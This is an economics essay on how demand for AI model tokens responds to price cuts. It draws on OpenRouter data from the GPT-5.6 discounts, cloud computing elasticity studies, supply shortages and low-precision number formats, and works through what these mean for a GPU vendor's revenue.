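Demirer and colleagues compared usage for about 20 days before and after several model releases, which gives some evidence of where demand for new models comes from. Nearly all early use of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not among the most capable models, seemed to add to total use without taking much from others. This suggests that low prices can bring in new work, but the market was growing quickly, and other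 events in the same weeks may have affected use.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

OpenAI made the largest recent price cuts, on two of the three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) that it launched on 9 July 2026. From 27 July to 14 August, Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which took the total discounts on OpenRouter to 60% and 90%. Sol stayed at its list price.

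The changes in use come from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. The last two columns are calculated from these changes as if the full discount had applied from the first day.

| Model | Total discount | Daily tokens relative to before | Spending relative to before | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Sol | none | 1.1 | 1.1 | |

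Luna's use grew more than Terra's, but its price fell much further, so demand for Luna was less elastic. Customers spent more on both models despite the discounts, as the Jevons paradox predicts. But the models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discounts began, so some customers would have started using them without the discounts.

Many of the extra tokens may also have shifted from other models. Terra and Luna's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Other developers' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so OpenRouter attributes about three quarters of the gain to share taken from competitors.

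Shares alone can't separate switching from new demand when total use is growing. Suppose OpenRouter handled 100 tokens a day before the discounts and 110 during them. Terra and Luna would have risen from 0.7 tokens to 8.6, and all other models from 99.3 to 101.4. If the other models would have stayed at 99.3 without the discounts, all 7.9 of Terra and Luna's extra tokens were new demand. If the other models would have grown by 10%, to 109.2, they lost 7.8 tokens, and almost all the extra use was switching. Sol's growth of 11% points towards switching, but Sol was also new and may have lost customers to the cheaper Terra and Luna.

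About 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the discounts kept using them in the first six days after the discounts ended, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. These percentages include customers who had started using the models before the discounts.

Daily use of the two models was 1.38 times as high in those six days as during the discounts, even though their prices had doubled. OpenRouter (2026) attributed this mostly to "a few whales" (very large customers). Such customers could also account for part of the earlier jump, so 1.9 and 1.1 are unreliable measures of how the market responds to price.

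### Estimates from cloud computing

Cloud companies have rented out ordinary computers for much longer than they have rented out AI models, so there are more studies of the customers who rent computers. Hull and Sattath collected several of these studies for a paper on cryptocurrency. If miners did matrix multiplications for AI instead of useless calculations, their mining rewards would make AI computing cheaper, and total electricity use could rise if demand for AI computing were elastic enough.

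The oldest of these estimates, 1.2, is for Amazon's public cloud in 2013. It comes from *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, by Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, which also found that demand was extremely inelastic among companies that bought or rented whole servers. GPU vendors sell hardware mostly to large companies, which resemble the server buyers more than Amazon's early cloud users. But a cloud company buys servers because its own customers want computing, so in the long run its orders should depend on those customers' elasticity.

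The table puts the cloud figures beside the estimates for AI models.

| What became cheaper | Elasticity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One company's version of an open model | 1.08 to 1.11 | Demirer and colleagues |
| One developer's models in one class | 0.78 to 1.10 | Lisk |
| One model version | 0.36 to 0.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Amazon's public cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Groups of virtual machines | 0.63 to 0.94 | Hull and Sattath |
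| Cloud machines at spot and standard prices | about 0.5 | Hull and Sattath |

Newer cloud studies report lower elasticities than the 2013 study. Demand may become less elastic as a market matures, but the studies also differ in method and in what they measure. Hull and Sattath found no estimate for matrix multiplication itself. In *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), Pass assumes that demand for AI inference is elastic, reasoning that lower prices make new uses worthwhile.

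### Why the long run may differ

Studying day-to-day price changes captures only quick reactions, such as sending a request to a cheaper seller. A company that wants to automate its customer service has to build the system, test it and find the budget, which can take a year. Demirer and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out a Jevons effect over longer periods.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the long run, the price of a given level of ability falls by about 70% a year, mostly because developers release better models and only rarely because they cut the price of an old one. A study that compares companies selling the same model can't measure price declines that come from better models.

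Customers seem to take much of the gain from cheaper computing as better quality. According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price per token on OpenRouter stayed about the same in 2025 because customers moved to more capable models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) points out that this average uses list prices, which can differ from what customers paid. If the average price paid stays the same, total spending grows as fast as the number of tokens.

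OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026. Over the same period, the price of a given level of ability fell by 70% a year, or roughly 25-fold in total. If price alone had caused the growth in use, the elasticity would be about 3. But the models also got better, developers began to build agents that use far more tokens per task, and OpenRouter became better known. Each of these would have increased use even at constant prices, so the true long-run elasticity must be lower than 3. How much lower is unknown, and it could still be well above 1.

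### How shortages hide the response

Sales during a shortage mainly reflect what the industry can supply, as with Huawei's Ascend chips. *Usage Patterns and the Economics of the Public Cloud* (Kilcioglu, Rao and colleagues, 2017) treats the supply of data centres as fixed in the short run. The shortage was severe in 2026. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Alphabet's chief executive as saying in July that the company was still short of supply, and Amazon's as saying that it would not have enough capacity in 2026 or 2027.

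Suppose customers want 150 units of chip time at current prices and the industry can supply only 100. A new format then halves both the chip time and the price per token. If the price elasticity of demand for tokens is 0.8, customers now want 131 units of chip time, and if it is 1.2, they want 172. The GPU vendor still sells every chip it can make in both cases, so its sales figures would be the same whether the format reduced demand for chip time by 13% or raised it by 15%. Until supply catches up, the difference appears only in waiting lists and prices.

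Shortages also make sellers less likely to pass on their savings. Tunguz, a venture investor, notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5, and that the price of Google's leading Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. These models are better than the ones they replaced, so the price of a given level of ability may still have fallen.

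### The missing estimate for precision

None of these studies isolates the effect of using fewer bits. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) lists quantization, mixture-of-experts designs and better serving software as reasons for a Jevons-like rise in use, but doesn't separate their effects. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models can always use more computing to improve their answers, so developers would reinvest any saving from quantization. This is plausible, but the argument includes no estimate of the effect's size.

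*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) divides the fall in token prices among possible causes. It compares GPT-3, at $60 per million input tokens in 2020, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 in 2025, a 600-fold drop. Du finds that GPU hardware explains almost none of the fall in costs, and he assigns nearly all of it to a remainder he calls technology, which includes quantization, mixture-of-experts designs and faster ways of generating tokens. Even if native 4-bit arithmetic had provided a 3.3-fold saving over that period, other causes would still have had to cut prices about 180-fold.

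OpenAI's price cuts in July don't provide a test either. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the company credited the cuts to more efficient serving systems, and that cheap Chinese models were also putting pressure on its prices. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had used GPT-5.6 Sol to spread requests better across its servers and remove wasted work from the model's calculations, neither of which is a change of number format.

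Better data might already exist. Demirer and colleagues mention in a footnote that companies selling the same open model may run it at different precisions. A study could record each seller's format and compare its prices and usage before and after a move from FP8 to NVFP4. This would show how much of the saving reached customers and how they responded, though the study would still have to separate new demand from customers switching from other sellers.

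### What a GPU vendor earns from the spending

Even a good estimate of the market's elasticity would settle only part of the question, because a GPU vendor receives only part of the spending:

vendor's revenue = total computing spending × share spent on AI chips × vendor's share of chip spending.

Total spending is growing quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud companies to spend about $325 billion in 2025 and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. Those forecasts were probably too low, since Tunguz reports that Amazon alone now plans to spend $220 billion this year. The two shares in the table are illustrative.

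| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing spending | $325 billion | $500 billion |
| Share spent on AI chips | 50% | 45% |
| Vendor's share of chip spending | 80% | 65% |
| Vendor's revenue | $130 billion | $146 billion |

The vendor's revenue rises by 12.5% even though both shares fall. If total spending had stayed at $325 billion, the lower shares would have cut its revenue to $95 billion.

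Low precision could change the share of spending that goes to chips, as well as total spending and the vendor's share, if buyers need fewer chips for the same work. In the table's example, the fall in both shares reduces the vendor's revenue by 27% before any growth in spending. If low precision halved the cost of computing and nothing else changed, the elasticity would have to be about 1.45 to keep the vendor's revenue the same, which is higher than any estimate in the table of elasticities above.
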